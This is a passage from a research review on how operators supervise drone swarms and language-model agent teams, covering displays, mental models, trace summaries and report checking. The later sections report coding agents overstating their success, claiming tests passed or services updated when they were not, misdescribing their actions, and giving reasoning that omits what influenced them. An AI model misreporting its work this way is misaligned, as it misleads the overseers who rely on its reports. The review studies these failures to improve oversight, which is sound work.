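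People seem to be aware of this trade-off. Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, showed 100 people two 35-second videos of 50 simulated drones. The first showed the drones as black dots, and the second as a heat map, in which colour represents how densely the drones cover an area. Participants then chose the display they would prefer in various situations:

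| Situation | Prefer dots | Prefer heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Larger swarm | 21 | 79 |
| Time is critical | 28 | 72 |
| Showing motion and coverage | 31 | 69 |
| Limited communication | 43 | 57 |
| Time is not critical | 43 | 57 |
| Transparency | 44 | 56 |
| Detecting errors | 74 | 26 |

The preferences in the first three rows and the last were significant. Participants also rated the heat map as more usable and more acceptable overall. But they only watched the videos and did not control the drones or answer questions about them, so the study measures only which display people liked. Everyone saw the dots first, which may have made the heat map easier to follow. The result for errors is the most useful, because it goes against the general preference for the heat map. Divband Soorati and colleagues suggest keeping the heat map as the main display and adding individual drones as a diagnostic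 tool.

Their later interface addresses another weakness of both kinds of display. A dot or an icon looks the same whether its information is current or a minute old. In their system, drones exchange information only with neighbours and with an operator in range, so the operator's picture is always partly out of date. The interface therefore has two heat maps. A belief map shows what the drones have found in each part of the area, and a confidence map shows how certain that information is. Confidence rises when a drone visits a place and fades as the information ages. An operator who sees no fire in one corner of the belief map can check whether any drone has been there recently.

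### What, why and what next

All these displays concentrate on what the collective is doing. In 2014, Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory set out a broader framework, now widely used in robotics, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. It divides the information that an interface should provide into three levels: what the system is doing, why it is doing it, and what it predicts will happen next. The levels follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe the information provided rather than the operator's understanding, as hers do. A display can therefore include a forecast that the operator never notices or does not believe.

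The icon display is strong on the first level of this framework and weak on the other two. The quadrants, values and levels of support all describe the present. The travelling outline shows where a collective is going, but appears only once the move has begun. Nothing on the screen explains why one target is gaining support faster than another. An operator who did not know that the bias-reducing model corrects for distance could easily mistake a poor but distant target's rapid gains for a fault. Showing each target's current rate of recruitment, and how much of it comes from the correction, would provide some of the missing second-level information.

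Some evidence suggests that forecasts are worth adding. Roundtree and colleagues describe a circular display around a hub. The display stretches in the direction where support is growing, and they report that this indication of the collective's future heading helped operators act. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) found in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* that a predictive display helped to remove the effects of communication delay.

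But more information does not reliably produce better understanding. In the prediction experiment with four displays, people predicted no better when shown the position and heading of every robot than when shown a centre and an ellipse. The icon operators, who kept more windows open at once, answered more questions correctly but also found the task more mentally demanding. Extra information takes up space and attention, and the benefit may disappear if the operator has to search for the important part. Designers can avoid some of this problem by using other senses. In a study of convoy protection that Kolling and colleagues describe, sixteen operators responded faster to information about a swarm when it was conveyed through sight, sound and touch together.

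None of these experiments added the framework's three levels one at a time. They support showing operators a forecast in some conditions, especially when information arrives late, but they do not show whether explaining why the collective is changing would improve operators' decisions.

### No best combination

The value of a display also depends on what the collective leaves for the operator to do. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, Roundtree and colleagues extended their comparison to the baseline model, which leaves the operator to build support for a target. The averages for the four combinations were:

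| | Dots, bias-reducing | Dots, baseline | Icons, bias-reducing | Icons, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all decisions | 75.0% | 75.3% | 88.4% | 92.9% |
| Correct, difficult decisions | 66.2% | 60.6% | 81.4% | 88.5% |
| Decision time | 4.32 min | 5.67 min | 3.97 min | 5.32 min |
| Perception questions correct | 58.6% | 80.0% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Projection questions correct | 65.5% | 52.4% | 89.9% | 76.8% |
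| Mental demand | 19.3 | 18.3 | 23.6 | 16.5 |
| Investigate commands per decision | 2.10 | 8.72 | 1.78 | 4.74 |

The icon display with the baseline model was the most accurate combination, and the same display with the bias-reducing model was the fastest. Roundtree and colleagues had expected the icon display and the bias-reducing model to work best together, because each had done well in an earlier evaluation. They concluded that no single combination provided the best transparency, and that designers cannot simply combine the parts that did best in separate tests.

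The two models seem to encourage different kinds of awareness. With both displays, operators answered more perception questions correctly under the baseline model and more projection questions correctly under the bias-reducing one. Operators who have to build support themselves must keep track of the present state. But the future depends largely on their own next commands, which may make a question such as "Will support for Target 1 decrease?" harder to answer. Perhaps surprisingly, the icon operators found the baseline model less mentally demanding, even though it required more than twice as many commands to investigate a target. This suggests that supervising a collective that makes its own decisions can take more thought than directing one that cannot.

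Under the baseline model, operators who saw the dots also intervened more, issuing nearly twice as many investigate commands per decision as those who saw the icons. The icon display outlines a target in blue once the target has enough support for the operator to order a move, so operators using it may have found it easier to tell when they had done enough.

In both experiments, operators used the baseline model last, after practising with the other models, so practice may explain some of its higher accuracy with the icons. Practice is less likely to explain the longer decision times, since people usually get faster with experience. Operators using the icons took about a third longer per decision when they built support by hand.

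## How operators form mental models and where these fail

An operator can read every figure on the display correctly and still give the wrong command, because predicting what the collective will do next also requires a mental model. Operators form this model partly from instruction, such as being told that a collective commits to a target at 30% support, and partly from analogy with familiar things, such as a bee colony or a committee. They add to it by watching the collective and seeing how it responds to their commands.

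All of these can mislead operators. A trainer may leave out a fact the operator later needs. An operator who thinks of the collective as a committee may expect a strong case made late to change the outcome, although committed drones have stopped deliberating. Operators who learn by watching see only the situations that happen to arise. When support for a target rises after a command, the operator can't easily tell how much it would have risen without the command.

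Walker notes that people have little everyday experience of swarms, so researchers know little about how operators see them or learn to predict them. Operators do know flocks of birds and schools of fish, which inspired many artificial swarms. This familiarity probably helps them more with recognising a swarm's pattern than with controlling it, since few people have tried to steer a flock.

### Teaching people how a device works

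Operators may not need to know how a system works. Almost everyone can use a telephone, but very few people could explain the network behind it. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested whether operators need this knowledge, using a control panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two buttons and four lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

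Half of the participants first learned that the panel fired the phasers of the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship through an energy booster into a main and a secondary accumulator, and the selector connected one of the accumulators to the phasers. This group saw a diagram of the connections and had to pass a test on it. The other half learned the same ten procedures by rote.

| | Taught how it works | Taught by rote |
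|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 s | 270 s |
| Correct, all retention tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct after one week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts used where possible, after one week | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 s | 20.1 s |

Learning how the device worked took 19 minutes on average and saved less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so someone who only had to get through the training would have finished sooner by rote. Knowing how the device worked helped people afterwards to remember the procedures and improve on them. Four of the ten contained unnecessary steps. For example, if the booster's light stayed off when the power came on, a person who knew what the light meant could report the fault at once instead of trying to fire first.

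In a second experiment, ten other people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew how the device worked took an average of 7.4 actions to first make the light flash, and the shortest method took 7. Four of the other five took an average of 26 actions to find a method that needed only 5. After more practice, the two groups dealt with malfunctions in about the same number of actions. Trial and error worked but took many unnecessary button presses, which is fine on a practice panel. In the four-collective task, however, an operator who experiments with the command to move cannot influence the collective again until the move is over.

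Kieras and Bovair argue that knowing how a device works helps only if it lets people infer what to do. A follow-up by Kieras, in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, supports this view. Information made an important difference when people could infer the exact steps from it, but information about a system's overall purpose or general principles did not. By this standard, operators should learn that the drones can receive orders only in the hub, but they don't need to learn the history of research on honeybees.

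The lesson on how the device worked also made people more likely to give up without pressing the firing button because they wrongly concluded that the device was unusable. Such mistakes made up 28% of their errors (roughly 49 cases) and 5% of the rote group's (roughly 15), even though the rote group made far more errors overall.

People also did not always use what they knew. In one malfunction, the phasers were broken but the main accumulator's light was on, which meant that the accumulator was working and that switching to the secondary one could not help. About 80% of the people who had learned how the device worked still tried the secondary accumulator, as did about 90% of the rote group. Kieras and Bovair think both groups had merged the malfunction procedures into one habit of always trying the other accumulator.

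### Why knowing the rules is not enough

The phaser panel is an easy case because power flows through it in only one direction. Anyone who knows its parts (the booster, the accumulators and the phasers) and the rules for when power passes from one to the next can trace the path on the diagram and predict what the device will do. In a collective, each drone that changes its decision alters the conditions for the others, so an operator has no such path to trace.

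A small calculation with the original decision model shows the difficulty. Suppose that two targets are equally far from the hub. Target A is worth 1.0 and has 30 supporters, target B is worth 0.8 and has 50, and the remaining 120 drones are uncommitted. Leave out discovery, abandonment and travel. The growth rate per supporter is then the rate of recruitment minus the rate of inhibition by the rival:

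A: 1.0 × 0.60 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40
B: 0.8 × 0.60 − 1.0 × 0.15 = 0.33

A is growing faster in proportion to its size, but B has more supporters recruiting for it, so B gains 16.5 drones per unit of time while A gains 12. Under these equations, B reaches the quorum of 60 supporters when A has only about 37, and the collective commits to B, the worse target. If the quorum were 100, A would slowly overtake B and reach the quorum first.

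An operator could know every rule, including the quorum, and still predict the wrong winner. Each drone chooses the same way in both cases. The result depends on whether A's faster growth overcomes B's head start, which people are unlikely to predict without doing the calculation or having watched many similar cases.

Training for operators of collectives therefore needs to teach directly how the whole group behaves. A trainer could show recorded decisions, stop each one halfway and ask trainees which target the group will choose. A rule of thumb such as "a clear early lead usually holds, even for a worse target" is less precise than the equations, but an operator can apply it in the time available.

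### What people learn by using a system

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested whether operators pick up the rest through experience, using a music recommender that let people create and adjust internet radio stations. All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson in using it, and 30 of them had another 15 minutes on how it chose songs. Those 30 were told, among other things, that the recommender judged artists to be similar if people described them in similar words. A rare word such as "Merseybeat" therefore steers a station more effectively than a common one such as "oldies".

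Participants used the system at home over five days. At the beginning and end, they answered six questions about which of four actions would best achieve a given result, and their scores reflected both correctness and confidence. The group with the extra lesson scored higher both times, and neither group's average changed significantly between the two tests. The group without the lesson had not learned how the system worked by using it, but their confidence in their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as the other group's 5.3.

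That combination is a problem for anyone who relies on experience to train operators. The practical benefit of understanding the system was less clear. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with their stations. People whose scores improved most during the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but the improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. The system's library may have hidden some of the benefit, since it covered only about 5,300 artists and nobody could steer a station towards music it didn't have.

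People do learn some systems through use. Kulesza and colleagues mention research in which people learned the main features of a gesture recognition system by using it repeatedly, and the operators who chose between gathering and dispersing a swarm also improved with practice. Feedback is one likely reason these systems were easier to learn than a music recommender. A gesture recogniser responds at once, and the user knows what the right response was. When a recommender plays a disappointing song, the cause could be the latest instruction, an earlier one or a gap in the library.

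The four-collective task falls in between. Operators see which target each collective chooses, but only after several minutes, during which they may have issued several commands and the drones have also been making their own decisions. Roundtree and colleagues argue that operators understood the collectives better under the baseline model because it involved them more in the decisions. This is plausible, since people who issue more commands have more chances to see their effects, but the evidence is thin. With the icon display, operators answered 91.4% of comprehension questions correctly under the baseline model and 88.4% under the bias-reducing model. With the dots, they answered 65.2% correctly under the baseline model and 72.3% under the bias-reducing model. Neither difference was significant.

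### How much to explain

People may not learn how a system works by using it, so their understanding depends heavily on what they are told. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) call an explanation sound to the extent that what it says is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. "The drones choose the most valuable target" is unsound, because distance and chance also affect the choice. "Supporters of a target recruit uncommitted drones" is sound but very incomplete.

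In one study, 17 people each received up to eight song recommendations, with explanations on paper. The recommender first found 15 listeners with similar taste among about 200,000, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees. The least sound explanations replaced the trees with a much simpler rule based on a single feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations showed all 15 similar listeners and a diagram of the whole process.

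Kulesza and colleagues found that three of the four people who understood the recommender best had explanations that were both very sound and very complete. The team had expected a moderate amount of both to work better, but most people in that group scored near the bottom, as did those whose explanations were sound but incomplete. People who saw the real decision trees focused much of their attention on them and expressed about twice as much uncertainty as the others. Simplified but complete explanations gave the second-best average understanding, though people trusted them least. One participant couldn't see why the recommender kept going back to loudness. With only four or five people in each group, these rankings are suggestive at best.

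People in every group made two mistakes that operators of collectives might well make too. All 17 assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though one of the sheets listed everything it used. They also talked much more about the songs' features than about how the recommender combined them, and some treated a single feature as the whole reason for a choice. An operator who thinks this way would attribute a collective's decision to the target's value and forget that early supporters recruit later ones.

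First impressions of a system also tend to last, so it is worth getting the first explanation right. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Tullio and colleagues of a system that predicted whether office workers were available. When the system's behaviour contradicted users' beliefs about it, they often fitted the new evidence into their existing mental model.

### Repeating an order that has already worked

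The operators who repeated an order to abandon a target give a small example of how a mental model can fail. The second order had no effect, because one order stays in force until the collective reaches its next decision or the operator cancels it. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that the remaining support in the target's window made these operators think the first order had failed. This explanation has not been established, and some of the repeated orders may have been slips.

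The order could have worked even though the window still showed some support. A drone that is out assessing the target cannot receive the order until it returns to the hub. When a hub moved to a new site, a few drones occasionally got lost and stayed behind. They could keep exploring an abandoned target indefinitely because they never received the order to stop.

The operators' belief was understandable. The command to investigate a target works on ten drones at a time, so repeating it is the right way to build more support. The command to abandon a target uses the same sequence of clicks, so an operator could assume that it works the same way. The command log may have reinforced this assumption. It marked a completed investigate command in red but kept a green mark beside an abandon command to show that it was still active, which an operator could easily take to mean "not finished yet".

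The mistake was rare. Operators gave more abandon commands than there were targets to abandon 2.7% of the time with the icon display and 1.2% with the dots, not a significant difference. Most operators never did this, but some did it up to 25% of the time on difficult decisions. Each unnecessary command wasted only a few clicks, but the misunderstanding behind it could do more harm, since an operator who thinks the collective is ignoring orders may intervene more than necessary or stop trusting the controls.

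Roundtree and colleagues propose showing zero support as soon as the operator gives the order and removing lost drones from the display after a certain time. In their later comparison of models and displays, they also suggest showing how many drones are lost.

Showing zero would probably stop most of the repeated commands, but the figure would be false at first. This hardly matters for lost drones, which cannot recruit from outside the hub, so zero fairly describes the support that affects the decision. It matters more for drones still on their way back and when the radio link fails. If an order never reached the hub, the window would show zero while fifty drones kept recruiting for the target, and the operator would lose the only figure that could reveal the problem.

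The change would also leave the operator's mental model uncorrected. Someone who believes that orders take effect instantly would see that belief confirmed, and might then be puzzled when an investigate command took time to work. Showing the number of lost drones is better in this respect because it explains the discrepancy. A target's window could show "Abandoned: 4 drones not yet informed, 3 lost". This is longer and slower to read than a zero, and the icon display was already cluttered. But the operator can see from it that the order is in force and doesn't need repeating, and the failure isn't hidden.

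### Mental models of agent teams

Operators may find it particularly tempting to think of language-model agents as people, because the agents write ordinary sentences and often refer to themselves as "I". The experiments with control panels, recommenders and drones suggest where this comparison might mislead operators, but they cannot show how often it does.

One likely mistake is to treat a team of agents as a single person. Each agent has only its own instructions and the messages and files it has received, but an operator who reads the orchestrator's reports and replies to the orchestrator may naturally assume that all the agents share the same information. Suppose a team is comparing suppliers, and the operator tells the orchestrator that delivery must now take at most two weeks instead of six. Unless the orchestrator passes the change on, an agent that is already comparing prices may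 finish its work under the old limit, like a drone that was away from the hub when the order to abandon a target arrived. The drone operator could at least see some remaining support, whereas the final report may present its conclusions with confidence and give no sign that the price comparison was outdated.

Operators are also likely to mistake a competent presentation for a correct result. A clear, well-organised report from a colleague is some evidence of care, because it took effort to write. A language model can write equally polished prose about a contract that an agent read correctly and one that it misread. Experience may not correct this assumption. The radio listeners without the extra lesson became more confident over five days without understanding the system any better, and an operator who never checks the agents' results gets even less feedback than they did.

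If Kieras and Bovair are right about what makes knowledge useful, operators of agent teams mainly need to know which agents exchange messages, which files each agent reads, and when a new instruction reaches work already in progress. They can infer from these facts where to send a correction. The graph of subtasks in the prototype by He and colleagues shows much of this information. Operators learn less reliably by giving instructions and watching what happens, because the orchestrator may divide the same request differently the next time.

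## Explaining what language-model agents did and why

People who give work to language-model agents often do something else while the agents run, then judge the result afterwards. Dhanorkar and Passi found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that developers also plan with agents and watch them in real time. Anyone who reviews the work later, however, depends on the trace, which is the record of the agent's work. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), traces typically contain the planned steps, descriptions of the agent's actions and the reasons for them, and summaries of groups of actions. They may also include citations and screenshots of the web pages the agent used.

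It is difficult to decide how much of an agent's actions and reasoning to show operators. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, while the agent's final report made a median of four claims. On average, the report mentioned only 9.4% of the actions. A report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log, but a short report may well omit an action that went wrong, and few people will read the whole log to find it. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped or gave up on reading the agents' displayed reasoning because there was too much of it.

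### Errors that people miss in a full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this problem, each with twelve employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. All three studies used Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files, and the user can edit the plan or take over the browser.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and checked the results with the system's ordinary trace. The tasks were to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of twelve for the aquarium passes.

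The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay less, and only two participants realised this. In the failed pizza attempt, the trace listed three items as added to the basket, which contained only two, and the participant believed the trace after reading it.

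Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, which probably made errors harder to spot. But the study tested only one display, and participants were handling three tasks at once, so it cannot show how many errors a shorter trace would have prevented.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions and their order. A citation summary briefly explained the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. Participants could always open the full trace. They judged whether each answer was correct or said they had too little information to tell. For some tasks, the researchers counted "too little information" as the right response.

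| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39.1% | 52.2% | 65.2% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| All answers judged correctly | 57.1% | 62.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Average preference rank (of four, including the full trace) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The seemingly large gap on wrong answers comes from a small sample, with 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each summary also had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier.

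Participants' comments on their mistakes are more informative. Six of the twelve said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it can show an agent visiting the right website, opening the right directory and reading an entry, which looks sensible even if it was the wrong entry. But participants also struggled when they weren't shown the process. They opened the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary, and one participant found the specification's context "very torn apart". On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those who ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first.

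### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the full trace and added requirements and assumptions below it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether the agent had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item took the reader to the passage and screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

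| | Original display | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence out of 7, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence out of 7, when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

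Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread of the data, so that seconds and confidence ratings can go on one scale:

g = J × (mean with new interface − mean with original display) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the two sets of data combined, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects the result because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. When people caught a wrong answer, they did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the ratio is −0.67, and multiplying by a J of 0.97 gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

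A large g can come from a handful of observations, so the intervals matter. They give the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so twelve people were too few to tell whether the interface raises, lowers or does not change accuracy. The interval for catching errors faster includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence barely excludes it. The last two intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people.

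The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, which the effect sizes don't show. The whole difference in accuracy comes from two right answers that people rejected with the original display. In this sample, the new interface did not help participants catch more errors overall, and those who missed errors felt more confident with it.

The ticks may be partly to blame, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect. They wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was mistaken, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met received a green tick. Readers who trusted that tick were relying on the agent's own account, presented more convincingly.

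Passing software tests can mislead people in the same way. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write Python functions with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the checks that participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they found the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. A designer who shortens checking time should therefore make sure that people are not simply checking less.

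### Showing the process or the outcome

These results support designs that compare the outcome with what the user asked for, but good evidence also supports showing the process. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram and marks failed ones in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded sessions, five with VibeTrace and five with the ordinary text log. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and took 44.0 seconds per question compared with 99.7.

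The two studies gave people different tasks, which may explain why this result differs from the poor one for flowcharts. Participants in the VibeTrace study had to identify what the agent had done, where an error occurred or what caused it, and the answers were in the trace. The flowchart readers had to decide whether an answer was right, which could depend on a page that the agent never opened and that the flowchart therefore didn't show. VibeTrace was also compared with a weak baseline, a raw terminal log, and its designers wrote the questions.

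A developer who knows that something failed therefore probably needs to see the process, while someone who does not know whether anything did should start with the requirements. If a team of agents recommends a supplier, for example, the interface could first show the requirement that delivery take at most two weeks and the agents' assumption that prices would hold for a year. A user who doubts either one could follow a link to the part of the process behind it. The third study tested much the same combination and found no increase in errors caught, so the support for it comes more from what users asked for than from measured performance.

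An explanation should include the agent's assumptions even when they are correct, because they show where the agent chose one path over another. A list of completed actions often omits these choices. Participants also wanted to know what information the agent had looked for and failed to find, and which sources it had not consulted.

### Layered summaries and automated judges

Another approach lets the reader choose the level of detail. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), designed for teams of agents run by an orchestrator, has three layers. The top layer shows each plan, its main steps, their status, the agents involved, and where the orchestrator changed course. Opening a step shows its operations and their results, and opening an operation shows the original log.

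Twelve developers each had 20 minutes to diagnose one failed task with DiLLS and 20 minutes to diagnose another with a chronological log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log, and rated their confidence at 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log. Both differences were statistically significant. The extra failures were mainly bad plans and skipped steps, which are hard to see while scrolling through individual operations.

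However, nobody established which of the reported failures were real. A longer list of failures is better only if they are real, and in the third Magentic-UI study, the new interface had raised people's confidence without helping them catch more errors. The developers' agreement is some evidence that the failures were real. For each task, three people worked independently with each display, and all three identified 58% of the failures reported with DiLLS, compared with 20% of those reported with the log. But everyone using DiLLS saw the same status labels and summaries, so they could all have made the same mistake.

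Those labels come partly from the agents, because DiLLS asks them to assess their own progress. One developer opened the details and saw that the agents had counted a step as progress when they had only found a web address they already had. This is a good reason to keep the original log accessible from every summary.

Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAgen*, interviewed 12 practitioners and then built a tool that turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A separate language model rates whether each task's output meets its goal, taking account of users' comments on earlier attempts. The ratings are yes (1), no (0) or unsure (0.5), and a ring around each task shows its average score over several runs.

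Eight people tried to repair two badly configured agent teams, one with XAgen and one with raw logs and a commercial monitoring tool. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart best. Some copied the judge's explanations straight into their new instructions for the agents. Wang and colleagues did not measure how quickly people found errors, whether their corrections worked or how often the judge was right. The favourable ratings are a reason to test these things. None of these studies asked people to predict what the agents would do with an altered task, which would have tested simulatability.

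### When the report does not match the work

To be useful, a clear explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it matches what happened or what actually produced the action. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from randomly sampled coding sessions with the records of the work. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

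The agents had usually done real work. One agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally. It froze as soon as the user tried it.

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. That share may be too high for reports in general, since users are more likely to notice that a program still crashes than that the agent has miscounted some files. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) has a similar limitation because it classifies failures reported by users, who can report only what they have discovered. It includes 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent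 misdescribed its own actions.

Some reports are also skewed towards the original plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the planned, logged and reported actions into six broad types, such as reading and writing, and compared their order. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (ρ = 0.55). The measure is crude because most reports contain only a few claims, but the result suggests that an operator who approved the plan could mistake a report that matches it for confirmation that the agents followed it.

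### Whether stated reasons produced the action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an interface can display it as an explanation. Operators can check a report of an action against the log, but they have no comparable record of why the model acted, so researchers have to test the stated reasons indirectly.

One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful is to give it a question with a misleading hint. If the model follows the hint but its reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which Anthropic tested its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and another company's DeepSeek-R1. For some kinds of hint, the reasoning was faithful as little as 25% of the time.

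Newer results vary with the model, the hint and the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reported overall faithfulness of 69.7% when a language model scored the responses and 82.6% when a pipeline combining text patterns with another model scored them. Models mentioned hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. They also mentioned hints less often in their answers than in their reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, one of the two most consistent models, a simple keyword count found acknowledgements in 95.5% of its reasoning and 72.5% of its answers. An operator who sees only the answer may therefore miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

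Other experiments test whether the written reasoning affects what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two small Qwen models pairs of nearly identical histories, one with a file locked and the other with it unlocked. When the researchers swapped the reasoning between the two, the next action largely followed the reasoning, even where the reasoning contradicted the history. But when they changed only the statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. The conclusions and plan in the reasoning seem to have mattered more than any single fact, so an operator who corrects one sentence may not change the action.

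An agent's actions can also contradict its stated reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analysed 3,194 moves by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in a simple grid world. It gives three examples in which the model correctly stated that a wall blocked the way and then moved into it, but these don't show how often such failures happen. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated but drew those decisions incorrectly from their own reasoning. The measured rate of inconsistency varied about tenfold, depending on whether a program guessed the decision from free text or the agent marked it with an explicit tag.

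These findings are compatible because written reasoning can steer an action and still omit an influence on it. Such reasoning is sound but incomplete, in the terms Kulesza and colleagues use for explanations. The experiments used particular models and artificial tasks, so their percentages don't measure how often the agents in a working team give misleading reasons. The operator may also see only a shortened version of the reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied included any reasoning, and its median length was 40 characters.

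### Linking claims to the log

Designers can do more about false reports than about missing reasons. The developers Yan and colleagues interviewed distrusted summaries written by agents and preferred displays based on observable actions. An interface can provide both summaries and observable actions by linking each claim in a summary to the logged action that supports it. For "I updated the price list", the link would open the change to the file. Checking a claim that the agent left a file alone requires searching the log for any action that touched it.

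Claims about results need more care. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each one to the action that verified the result and marking those that no action verified. In one session, an agent reported that all tests had passed although it had only searched the text of the test files. A link to its latest command would have looked like evidence, but a search for a test run would have found none. The link should also identify the version checked, as the case of the healthy service running old software shows.

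A language model can do some of this matching. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and compare them with the log, guided by the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 59.7% when prompted only to find unfaithful claims. Some of the false alarms came from being too strict. In one case, it flagged a claim because nobody had confirmed that a file existed, although a successful installation normally creates that file.

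Not every automated checker does this well. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an older and smaller model to judge whether the log supported agents' claims. On 99 claims that were also judged by hand, the model accepted 67% and the human coder accepted 36%. They drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. An operator who relied on such a checker would have received false reassurance. Even FaithDetector misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, so an interface should distinguish "no problem found" from "verified".

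An interface should show the agents' stated reasons differently from these linked claims. It can label the reasons as the agent's own account, require agents to record each decision in a fixed field, and list what the agent had read before it decided. But someone would have to change an item on that list, such as a supplier's price, and run the agents again to learn whether it affected the decision.

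## Finding which input would change the outcome

An operator who wants to change a decision has to ask of each available control whether setting it differently would change the outcome. Chance plays a part in most of these systems, so the answer is a difference in probability. Let Y be the outcome the operator wants, x the present state and u a possible command. The strength of u as a lever is then

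P(Y | x, u) − P(Y | x, no command).

Many causes of a decision are things the operator cannot change. A short distance from the hub may be the main reason a collective favours a mediocre target, but the operator cannot move the target. The operator may also be able to fix a problem by changing something that did not cause it. If an agent took a wrong price from an outdated catalogue, the operator may have no access to the catalogue but could still tell the agent to ask the supplier for a quote. An operator who asks only what went wrong can therefore get a correct answer that they cannot act on.

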